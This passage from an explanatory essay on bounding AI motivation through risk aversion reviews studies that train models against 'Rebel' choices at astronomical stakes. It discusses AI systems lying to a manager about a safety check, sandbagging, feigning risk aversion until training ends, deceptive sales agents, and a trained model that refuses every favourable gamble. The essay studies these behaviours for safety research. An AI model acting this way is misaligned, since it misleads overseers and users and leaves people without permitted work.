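At $10 million, a CARA chooser would swap the coin toss for barely more than its worse result. None of the models was nearly that cautious. Opus 5 and Gemini were about as cautious as a logarithmic chooser, whose utility has no ceiling. A premium that levels off above the logarithmic figure as the stakes grow implies a ceiling, and one that levels off below it implies none. The premiums of all four frontier models were still rising at $10 million, so these results don't show whether any of them has a bounded drive.

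At small stakes, models have moved towards linearity. Offered a coin toss between 20 tokens and nothing, GPT-4.1 switched to the guaranteed amount at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral given the spacing of the offers. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly, which would also make their answers less sensitive to wording. Opus 5 was an exception. The paper's text calls it the most stable of the four frontier models in that comparison, but the paper's figures show that it was the least stable. Its successor, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose.

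Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will have a bounded drive by default. But all the gambles in this study had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

### Training on $100 gambles

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to train a bound, with the payment scheme for misaligned AIs in mind. Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but the gamble that matters, rebelling against people, has astronomical stakes and is far too dangerous to use in training. So they trained models only on choices with prizes of up to $100, using the CARA curve with α = 0.01 to determine the right answers. They then tested the models on choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Since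 such sums exceed the world economy, they prompted the models to treat them as representing a correspondingly vast quantity of resources.

Each test question at these stakes offers a choice between a safe option called Cooperate, which has a higher chance of a moderate payment, and a risky option called Rebel, which has a lower chance of a huge one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, initially chose Cooperate about 2% of the time. The table shows how each method changed that rate.

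| Method | What it does | Rate of choosing Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | the model learns to reproduce 1,000 worked CARA answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | the same, but in 300 questions two or three options tie for best | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | the model learns to prefer the CARA answer to the risk-neutral one in 600 pairs | 52% |
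| Activation steering | developers adjust the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters | 39% |

These figures come from the newest dated version, that of 2 July 2026. An undated workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods and calls the steering results mixed. Both versions report similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3, a Gemma model and a Llama model.

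The test at enormous stakes is essential because small gambles can't show whether a utility curve has a ceiling. For example, a CARA chooser with α = 0.01 and one with the unbounded utility function ln(1 + *x*/60) both value a coin toss for $100 at almost exactly $38, and their valuations of a $50 coin toss differ by less than a dollar. But the CARA chooser prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any larger sum, while the other prefers the 50% chance once the larger sum is big enough. Training on prizes up to $100 gives the model hardly any evidence about which curve to learn, so a rise from 2% to 70% is impressive.

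This is still far from a guarantee. A model with an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten. The safe answers may also come from something simpler than a bounded utility function, such as a habit of choosing whichever option is more likely to succeed. That habit wouldn't limit how much the model values a prize, so it wouldn't stop the model from telling a lie that was almost certain to win a huge one.

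Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to score written reasoning, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious alternatives 99.6% of the time. But recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and this result doesn't show that a model would act on the reasoning it ranks highest.

### Describing a risk-averse character

Dhoot and colleagues wrote a constitution describing the kind of agent they wanted, instead of teaching worked answers. The constitution is a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements about money and risk. One begins "I am risk-averse, not timid" and adds that the agent still accepts small risks when they are clearly worthwhile. Another gives the CARA formula. They wrote twelve versions, which differed in how many worked examples they included, whether they listed values along the curve, and whether they described an identity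 ("I am risk-averse") or a procedure ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…").

They then trained the model to behave as though the constitution were always in its prompt, using a method called on-policy distillation. The model answers a question, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, is also given the constitution and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the log of the ratio is ln 4, about 1.39. Training makes that token less likely, with a push proportional to this number. It makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the model did. Each run used 960 questions over 500 steps, with 128 answers per step. None of the questions offered a menu of numerical gambles,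 so the format of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was new to the trained models.

Dhoot and colleagues also repeated the earlier training recipes on the same four models. The table shows how often the models chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
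| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The constitution worked very well on the two Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models. The comparison slightly favours the constitution, because its figures come from the best of twelve training runs on the benchmark, while the other figures come from single runs. Supervised fine-tuning, which had produced 70% on Qwen3-8B, had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B. So nobody yet has a method that a developer could expect to work on a new model.

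The hard part seems to be making the character permanent. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models chose Cooperate at least about 85% of the time, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. But removing the prompt also removes the bound. The wording of the constitution also mattered. When it had no examples or listed values, Gemma-4-31B chose Cooperate 90.5% of the time at astronomical stakes with the version about identity, but only 54.5% with the version about procedures.

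To check that the models hadn't only learned to answer quiz questions, Dhoot and colleagues changed the format. They embedded the choice in a longer piece of work, required a software command, put the probabilities into words, or asked the model to divide a budget. Averaged over these four changes, the best constitution-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B gave the CARA answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with at most 57% for the other recipes. On the Gemma models, the best other recipe did better than constitution training.

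Surprisingly, the Qwen models did very well here after doing poorly on the original questions. The difference in format may partly explain this. The original questions came with an instruction to think briefly and return only a label, whereas the constitution describes an agent that writes out its calculations, and the trained Qwen3.5-9B typically wrote nearly 4,000 tokens when dividing budgets. However, the same model did well in both formats when it had the constitution in its prompt.

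### Caution that goes too far

A model can make safe choices at a high rate by following a cruder rule than the intended one. In a fifth changed format, the favourable gamble was the correct answer, and an agent with ten times the intended risk aversion would have refused it. The untrained Gemma-4-31B accepted the gamble in all 64 questions. After training on its best constitution, it refused all 64, and when dividing a budget it never put anything into the gamble, usually answering in two tokens. The same model accepted all 64 when the constitution was in its prompt, so distillation had apparently taught it to avoid gambles altogether instead of how steeply to discount them.

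This model scored 96.5% in the table above, so an evaluator who looked only at its refusal to rebel would have judged it the most successful. Excessive risk aversion also brings back the danger that an AI will steal a small sum it is sure of getting. The model's accuracy on questions designed to detect this fell from 82% to 61.5%.

Training also made all four models more impatient. On a standard set of written questions, the share of answers favouring a smaller reward now over a larger one later, averaged over the twelve constitutions, rose from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B, 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B, 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B and 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum. This training produced about half of the rise in the Qwen models but little or none in the Gemma models, where risk aversion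 itself seems responsible.

Impatience could make a model more or less honest. A lower discount factor γ reduces what the model can gain from a lie over a long project. But an impatient model also cares less about losing people's trust later, and that concern may be its main reason to be honest if *h* is small.

### Whose resources does the bound cover?

The constitution limits the model's caution to its own resources, and when the model handles a user's money, it is supposed to follow the user's attitude to risk. This is sensible for a financial assistant. The results for Gemma-4-31B roughly fit this rule. With the best constitution, the model's rate of CARA answers rose from 23% to 81% when the stakes were its own computing time, but only from 21% to 26% when they were a user's money. The rate stayed at 15% when the stakes were lives saved.

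In the safety check, however, the project belongs to the manager's company. A model that had learned this character perfectly could be indifferent to earning more than a few hundred dollars for itself and still value the company's project linearly. The bound wouldn't limit its motive for the false "yes". To protect honesty, developers would have to train the model to place a limited value on everything it might lie for, including benefits to its users.

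The constitution also uses the CARA curve, which has no lower bound, so successful training would strengthen the model's motive to lie when lying might avert a loss to itself. The training does not put *h* on the same scale as the curve, so even a perfect score on every gamble would not show whether the dominance condition holds.

### Training with real payments

An AI's answers about imaginary money may not match how it acts with real money, and a capable AI may realise that the gambles in its training are fake. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore proposes making real payments during training too. Thornley and MacAskill sketch two methods but have not yet tested either.

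In Resource Lottery Training, developers offer the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They reward the choice that has the higher expected utility under the intended utility curve, run the lottery the AI chose, and pay out any winnings. They also vary the prizes, the probabilities, the kind of resource and the AI's existing wealth.

Small real prizes are a poor way to train a gently curved utility function into a model. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $10 is worth $4.88 to a CARA agent and $5 to a linear one, so both would choose it over a guaranteed $4. Only guaranteed offers between $4.88 and $5 would distinguish the two. For an even chance of $100, the gap widens from 12 cents to $12, but each gamble the AI accepts costs developers $50 on average. A thousand accepted gambles would cost $50,000, which is affordable, but a million would cost $50 million.

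Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning would instead add payments to ordinary training. Developers choose the payments so that the AI's expected utility, on the intended curve, rises in step with its expected reward. For rewards *r* between 0 and 1 and α = 0.01, one rule that does this is

payment = −100 ln(1 − 0.98*r*)

since substituting it into 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) gives a utility of 0.98*r*. A reward of 0.5 earns $67 and a reward of 1 earns $391. The rule depends on a bounded reward, because the logarithm has no value once 0.98*r* reaches 1.

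Suppose the AI can complete a task by a reliable method with a reward of 0.6, or by a risky one with an even chance of 0 or 1. The reliable method has the higher expected reward, so training favours it. The reliable method pays $89, and the risky one pays $196 on average. An AI that values money linearly prefers the risky method, so it gets less reward on average and training corrects it. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) prefers the reliable method, so its preference already matches what training rewards.

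Thornley and MacAskill give two main reasons for optimism. First, risk aversion is easy to reward accurately, because a formula determines the right choice between two gambles, whereas it is hard to tell whether a million lines of code follow an instruction. CARA makes this easier, since the right choice doesn't depend on what else the AI owns or expects to receive. Second, risk aversion is a broad target. A misaligned AI might want paperclips or staples, and paying it could work in either case as long as it valued resources with steeply diminishing returns.

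Mikaelson and colleagues' results slightly support using meaningful stakes. They told models that the tokens they won would determine something else, such as money for a person or extra processors for an AI. Of the 20 reliable changes in behaviour, 18 were towards caution. But the prompts only described these consequences, and the models may not have believed them.

There is less reason for optimism about honesty, because an *h* above the whole range of the outcome drive is a narrower target than general caution about money, and sincerity can't be checked with a formula. If a lie fools the grader and raises the reward from 0.6 to 1, the AI earns $391 instead of $89. Thornley and MacAskill note that cheating on tasks is compatible with risk aversion in principle, and recommend testing whether training that rewards cheating weakens risk aversion. They also acknowledge that an ambitious AI could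 pretend to be risk-averse until training ended. It would choose correctly in every lottery, spend its winnings harmlessly, and rebel once it had a real chance of success.

### The missing honesty test

None of these results shows how the training affects lying. Zhang and colleagues' main results concern choices between gambles. Dhoot and colleagues looked for side effects on power-seeking, self-preservation, reasoning and willingness to leave an unpleasant conversation, but didn't test honesty.

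Experimenters could fill the gap by running the safety-check experiment proposed earlier on the same model before and after training. The model should act, for instance by filing a report, rather than say what it would do. They would also need comparison models trained for just as long, some on a risk-neutral constitution and others on an unrelated character, because distillation alone can change behaviour.

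Because that experiment varies *x* and δ separately, it could also show how tight a bound is. The table shows how often three kinds of model would lie, with *h* = 2 and noise of standard deviation 1 as before. The bounded drives follow the earlier project curve.

| Probability shift (δ) | Value of the project (*x*) | Linear drive | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 50% | 9% | 3% |
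| 10% | 1,000 | about 100% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 20 | about 100% | 88% | 5% |
| 50% | 1,000 | about 100% | 99.9% | 7% |

Raising *x* alone would be enough to identify the linear drive. The two bounded models look fairly similar until the lie makes a large difference to the project's chances. Only the model with a ceiling of 1 meets the dominance condition. If training had bounded the model's drive, but not tightly enough, the second and fourth rows would show it.

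The project should sometimes benefit the model, sometimes its user and sometimes strangers, to show whose outcomes the bound covers. In half of the cases, the lie should prevent a loss instead of producing a gain. A model that has learned the CARA curve without a floor should lie more often in those cases as the loss grows, even if it never lies to produce a gain.

Risk aversion could also make a model look honest, because a cautious model might avoid lying when somebody could find out, even if *h* were zero. The experiment therefore needs cases in which nobody could discover the lie, and others in which telling the truth is the risky option, perhaps because the model might lose its budget if it admits the missed check. If a model stopped lying after training but lied again in those cases, the training would have made it more cautious but not more honest.

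The number of trials limits what a clean result could show. As with the audits discussed earlier, detecting very rare lies would take tens of thousands of trials for each combination of *x*, δ and beneficiary.

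## What usefulness and competitiveness does a bound cost?

A model that meets the dominance condition never tells the manager a false "yes", so it gives up whatever it could have gained by lying. It might also stop working once its results are good enough, or reject plans that are unlikely to succeed but worth trying. Developers need people to use the model, so if it does less or worse work than a rival's unbounded model, they will be tempted to loosen the bound.

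All three losses occur with the earlier project curve, V = 1 − e^(−*x*/20), and *h* = 2. Improving a project from 60 units to 80 adds only 0.03 to V. A certain 5 units is worth 0.22, while a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 units is worth 0.001, although it yields twice as many units on average. And the model won't tell the false "yes" that would add 5 units to the expected value of a project worth 50. The first two losses come from the bound alone, because those choices don't involve lying and *h* doesn't affect them. The third comes from honesty, so any honest model has it, bounded or not.

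### Does a bounded model stop trying?

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill argue that an agent's utility function doesn't tell us how hard it will work. If they are right, a model could work as hard for the next 20 units, which it values at 0.03, as for the first 20, which it values at 0.63. For a risk-averse agent, going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, but this means only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. Rich people tend to work less for an extra dollar because they also care about the effort, and developers could train an AI to work equally hard at any level of wealth.

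To see when this reply succeeds, let *k* be the weight the model puts on the effort of another round of work. Suppose each round adds 20 units to the project, and the model continues as long as a round adds more than *k* to V. With *k* = 0.05 it stops at 60 units, with *k* = 0.01 it stops at 100, and with *k* = 0 it never stops. So diminishing utility reduces effort only if effort counts against an action. But developers may want it to count, because a penalty on effort keeps a bounded maximiser from running extra checks forever.

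Noise also weakens the reply. If the model's comparisons have noise of standard deviation 1, as in earlier examples, it chooses the first round of work over stopping 74% of the time but the fourth only 51%, even with *k* = 0.

A satisficer does stop at its target, by design. Its user loses whatever lies above the target but can set the target higher.

Risk aversion might make a misaligned AI more useful. A misaligned AI may deliberately underperform, or sandbag, on work that would make rebellion harder. Thornley and MacAskill point out that people are usually risk-averse and don't fully share their employers' goals, yet they do useful work for pay. Risk aversion makes it affordable to pay an AI for its best work too.

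### How much quality does a quantilizer lose?

The cost of quantilizing depends on how the quality of the available options varies. Suppose it follows a normal distribution under the baseline. The average quality of the best fraction *q*, in standard deviations above the mean, is

φ(*z*)/*q*

where φ is the height of the normal curve and *z* is the cut-off that a fraction *q* of options exceed. The table sets this against the earlier limit on lying, for a baseline that lies once in 1,000 replies.

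| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Limit on the rate of lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in *q* makes the limit on lying ten times looser but adds less quality than the cut before. Cutting *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.91 standard deviations of quality, and cutting it again to 0.001 adds 0.70. So for ordinary work, a developer can choose a fairly large *q* and keep much of the benefit.

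A maximiser does better the more options it can examine. The best of 100 options is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.24, and the best of a million is 4.86. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages 2.67 however many options the maximiser examines. It therefore loses nothing against a maximiser that examines 100 options, but with *q* fixed it falls further behind as the model's ability to search grows.

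### What happens to long shots?

The value of some work isn't normally distributed. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 possible research projects. One would produce a breakthrough worth 10,000 units and the others are worth 1 unit each, so that one project accounts for 91% of the total value.

If the model can recognise the breakthrough, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and an even baseline picks at random from the best ten projects, so it finds the breakthrough one time in ten and gets about 1,001 units on average. It loses 90% of the available value because the rule that limits how often it can tell a rare kind of lie also limits how often it can make a rare discovery. With 1,000 normally distributed options, it would lose 18% of the quality gained by searching.

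Usually nobody can recognise the breakthrough in advance. Each project is then a long shot with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing 10,000 units, so its expected value is about 10 units. If we ignore the small value of failures, the model with the project curve would choose a routine project worth a certain 5 units over the long shot. It would even choose a certain 0.02 units over the long shot.

Running many projects doesn't help. A thousand independent long shots have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough and an expected value of 10,000, compared with 5,000 for a thousand routine projects. If the bound applies to the total across projects, this model would give up all thousand long shots for a guaranteed 20 units.

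A CARA agent has the same limitation with money. For a chance *p* of a prize of any size, and otherwise nothing, it never gives up more than

−(1/α) ln(1 − *p*)

The table uses α = 0.01.

| Chance of winning | Most the agent would give up, however large the prize |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 |
| 10% | $10.54 |
| 50% | $69 |
| 75% | $139 |
| 95% | $300 |

This agent accepts good gambles that are likely to succeed. In worked examples from some of Dhoot and colleagues' constitutions, it should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, and a 95% chance of $2,000 to $150. But it should take a certain $3,000 over a 10% chance of $100,000. An investor who followed that rule would miss most of what makes early-stage investment worthwhile.

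Developers already accept some of this loss when they train models to behave well. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted under prompts meant to change it. A rival that aligns its models in the usual way therefore also loses some valuable long shots, though this training makes models much less cautious than a CARA curve with α = 0.01 would.

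### Making a cautious model take risks for its employer

Developers can widen the curve without changing its range, as in the earlier example of a drive that covered everyone alive. With V = 1 − e^(−*x*/*s*), the model prefers the long shot to the routine project when *s* is above about 6,300. But finishing a routine project is then worth less than 0.001, and even a slight aversion to effort would stop the model from doing it.

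Thornley and MacAskill suggest changing the payments instead. Hedge-fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, while their employers want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. Funds therefore structure salaries and bonuses to reward nearly risk-neutral trades. The laboratory could do the same for an AI that has CARA preferences about its own money by paying it, for a result worth *y* units,

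−100 ln(1 − 0.98*y*/10,000) dollars

A routine result earns about 5 cents and a breakthrough earns $391. The AI's expected utility is 0.00049 from the routine project and 0.00098 from the long shot, so it chooses the long shot, as the laboratory would want. This is the rule described earlier for rewards between 0 and 1, applied to the value of research.

The example supports their claim that an AI can be cautious for itself and bold for its employer. But the laboratory must name a maximum value in advance and catch any false reports of a breakthrough. The payments also add a drive whose range, nearly 1, counts toward the sum that *h* must exceed.

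### Work that is hard to check

Critics of the proposal object that paying an AI for good work improves the work only as far as the buyer can measure its quality. This problem would be most damaging in safety research, because a plan for aligning a more powerful AI can look sound and still fail. A misaligned AI could therefore submit a bad plan and still be paid.

Thornley and MacAskill propose delaying payment until people can judge the AI's work, and they calculate how much the delay adds to the payment. With the probabilities from their main example, good alignment research that ended the AI's chance of a successful rebellion would again cost about $394 in present value. If the developers need five years to evaluate the research and the AI discounts payments at 10% a year, the developers must promise about $633. A risk-neutral AI would instead risk getting caught, because it would value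 a successful takeover far more than any wage.

For this to work, the AI must think it is more likely to be paid for good work than to either rebel successfully or be paid for bad work. It is hard to make payment for good work sufficiently more likely than payment for bad work. If reviewers would eventually approve a good plan 85% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, good work raises the AI's expected utility by at most 0.05, and a modest aversion to effort would cancel that. Delaying payment helps only if the difference between good and bad work becomes clear later, and some safety failures would come to light too late for anyone to withhold payment.

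An honesty drive would help more here than a better payment scheme. An AI that won't mislead its reviewers will answer truthfully when they ask where its plan is weakest, so they can concentrate on those parts. This makes its work easier to check, which partly offsets the usefulness and competitiveness that honesty gives up elsewhere.

### Does the cost grow with ability?

One argument from 2026 is that bounds do little to reduce usefulness or competitiveness while AIs work at about a human level. A coding model can be as good as a human programmer even if its only goal is to write good code. Chess programs consider only legal moves and don't distract their opponents, yet they play far better than any person. Companies also have their own reasons to restrict agents, since a faulty one could lose their money or delete their files.

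According to the argument, a bound will reduce usefulness and competitiveness more as AIs surpass people and take on broader responsibilities, such as running a whole company. The calculations above support this. With a fixed *q*, a model loses nothing when it can compare 100 options, but over two standard deviations when it can compare a million. Similarly, a curve that flattens after a few dozen units makes little difference to someone choosing between small tasks but would badly distort the choices of a research director. Because models don't reach human level at everything at once, developers will probably notice the loss first in the areas where their models are strongest.

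### What the exam scores measure

The 2026 training studies found almost no loss of general ability. Zhang and colleagues report that their risk-aversion training didn't significantly hurt scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models, and each one's average MMLU-Redux score across the twelve constitutions stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained model's. Three of the four models improved on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained on the control constitutions, including the museum keeper's, scored in the same range.

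With 570 MMLU-Redux questions, the standard error of an 80% score is about 1.7 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, such small differences make it unlikely that training for risk aversion destroys much knowledge.

But these exams can't detect a loss of ambition. The models had to answer with a single letter, with extended reasoning off and a 32-token limit. A model that gives up early on long tasks would lose no marks, because choosing the right letter takes no more work than choosing a wrong one. The exams also don't test whether a model will attempt something that is unlikely to succeed. The Gemma-4-31B version that refused all 64 favourable gambles came from a group whose average exam score had barely changed.

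A more informative test would use a task that takes hours and has no maximum score, such as making a large program run faster. The model would have a generous budget and could choose between reliable small improvements and a complete redesign that might fail. Experimenters could then compare how long bounded and unbounded models kept working and how often they tried the redesign. Neither study ran such a test, so any loss of usefulness or competitiveness from these bounds in long projects remains unmeasured.

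### What does lying earn?

How much a model loses by being honest depends on how much it could gain by deceiving. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each time, 20 simulated customers, voters or readers compared two messages and chose one. Training then made the models more likely to write the kind of message the audience preferred. A variant called text feedback also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

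The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% would be a tie. False claims are those that another model, GPT-4o, classified as misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two settings.

| Setting and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims before | Messages with false claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
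| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's abstract presents a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing as a trade-off, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama run that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

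The table also gives an upper limit on how much of each gain could have come from lying. After training, 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches contained a misrepresentation. Even if those pitches won every vote and would have won none without the false claims, removing the claims would lower the win rate by only 2.6 points, less than half of the 5.9-point gain. By the same reasoning, false claims could account for at most 4.8 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media. In the elections the limit is larger than the gain, so lies could account for all of it. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing fewer false claims. These limits depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and it might not have counted vague exaggerations such as "high-quality materials".

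El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they never received a product, so they couldn't discover a false claim, return the purchase or avoid the seller next time.

Other studies also suggest that deception doesn't always help. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more deceptive without raising win rates in single-round bidding. In contests of several rounds, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. But those agents didn't learn from one contest to the next, and according to the paper's subtitle, deception wins when agents evolve.

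Commercial pressure does not always lead to more deception. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents sent more misleading messages when their revenue was falling and found no detectable increase. When revenue trends were measured over three days, the estimated odds of a misleading message were 0.85 times as high for agents with falling revenue as for other agents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so the odds could still have doubled.

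### Is trustworthiness worth money?

A seller who wants repeat business has less to gain from lying. Suppose a false claim raises the chance of a sale by 6 percentage points, and a customer who discovers it takes away ten future sales of the same value. The lie loses money if the chance of discovery is above 0.06/10, or 0.6%. A business lacks this incentive to be honest if it rarely sees the same customer twice or if its customers can't tell that they were misled.

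Simulated markets give this reasoning some support. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents acted as experts who knew better than their customers what the customers needed. The experts were dishonest by default and regularly offered deals on which customers could expect to lose money. When each expert and customer dealt only once and experts had no liability, the market broke down. Repeated dealing made the market much more efficient, but largely because experts learned to cut their prices, so the improvement isn't evidence that honesty was profitable.

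*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared simulated online markets that had only reputation scores with markets that also used warrants, a form of guarantee. With warrants, deception almost disappeared when sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, and sellers' profits were higher than with reputation alone. Honesty can therefore be profitable under suitable rules. In a price war, however, deception rose to about the level of the reputation-only market.

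### Would rivals leave their models unbounded?

How much usefulness and competitiveness a model loses under a bound probably depends on whom it might otherwise deceive. A company that uses an AI agent doesn't want false reports from it, and the manager in the safety-check example would rather know that nobody ran the check. A model that refuses to lie to its user may get fewer projects approved, but it doesn't deprive the user of anything they would want on reflection. Developers who sell models to businesses therefore have a commercial reason to make those models honest with users.

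Users may want a model to lie to other people on their behalf. A seller, for example, may want an agent that exaggerates to buyers, and a negotiator may want one that bluffs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in bargaining agents and warns that the same risk could arise wherever developers train agents to maximise financial gain. El and Zou note that the public usually bears the harm, while the company that deploys the model may answer for it only if a court finds the company liable.

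Suppose two sellers are otherwise equal, and a seller gains 2.6 percentage points of sales if only its model makes false claims. It then wins 52.6% of sales and the honest seller wins 47.4%. If both models lie, each seller wins half, the same as if both were honest. Each seller has a reason to lie whatever the other does, although neither gains when both do. A law against deceptive selling, if enforced, would remove that advantage, and each seller would still win half of sales. Marketplace operators could also act. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* points out that they control the rules on reputation and penalties.

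Such rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of honesty but not that of refusing long shots. A drug company or an investment fund could gain a lot from a model that pursues unlikely breakthroughs, and it might choose an unbounded model even if it had no interest in lying. Developers who wanted to keep those customers would need the payment schemes or wider curves described above, or a separate honesty filter that left the outcome drive unbounded.

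Customers also can't easily see whether a model has a bound. An unbounded model can pass low-stakes honesty tests too, so its developer can advertise the same results as a competitor whose model has a bound. Developers would have a stronger commercial reason to add a bound if independent auditors tested models in high-stakes cases where dishonesty would greatly change the probability of an outcome, and published the results.
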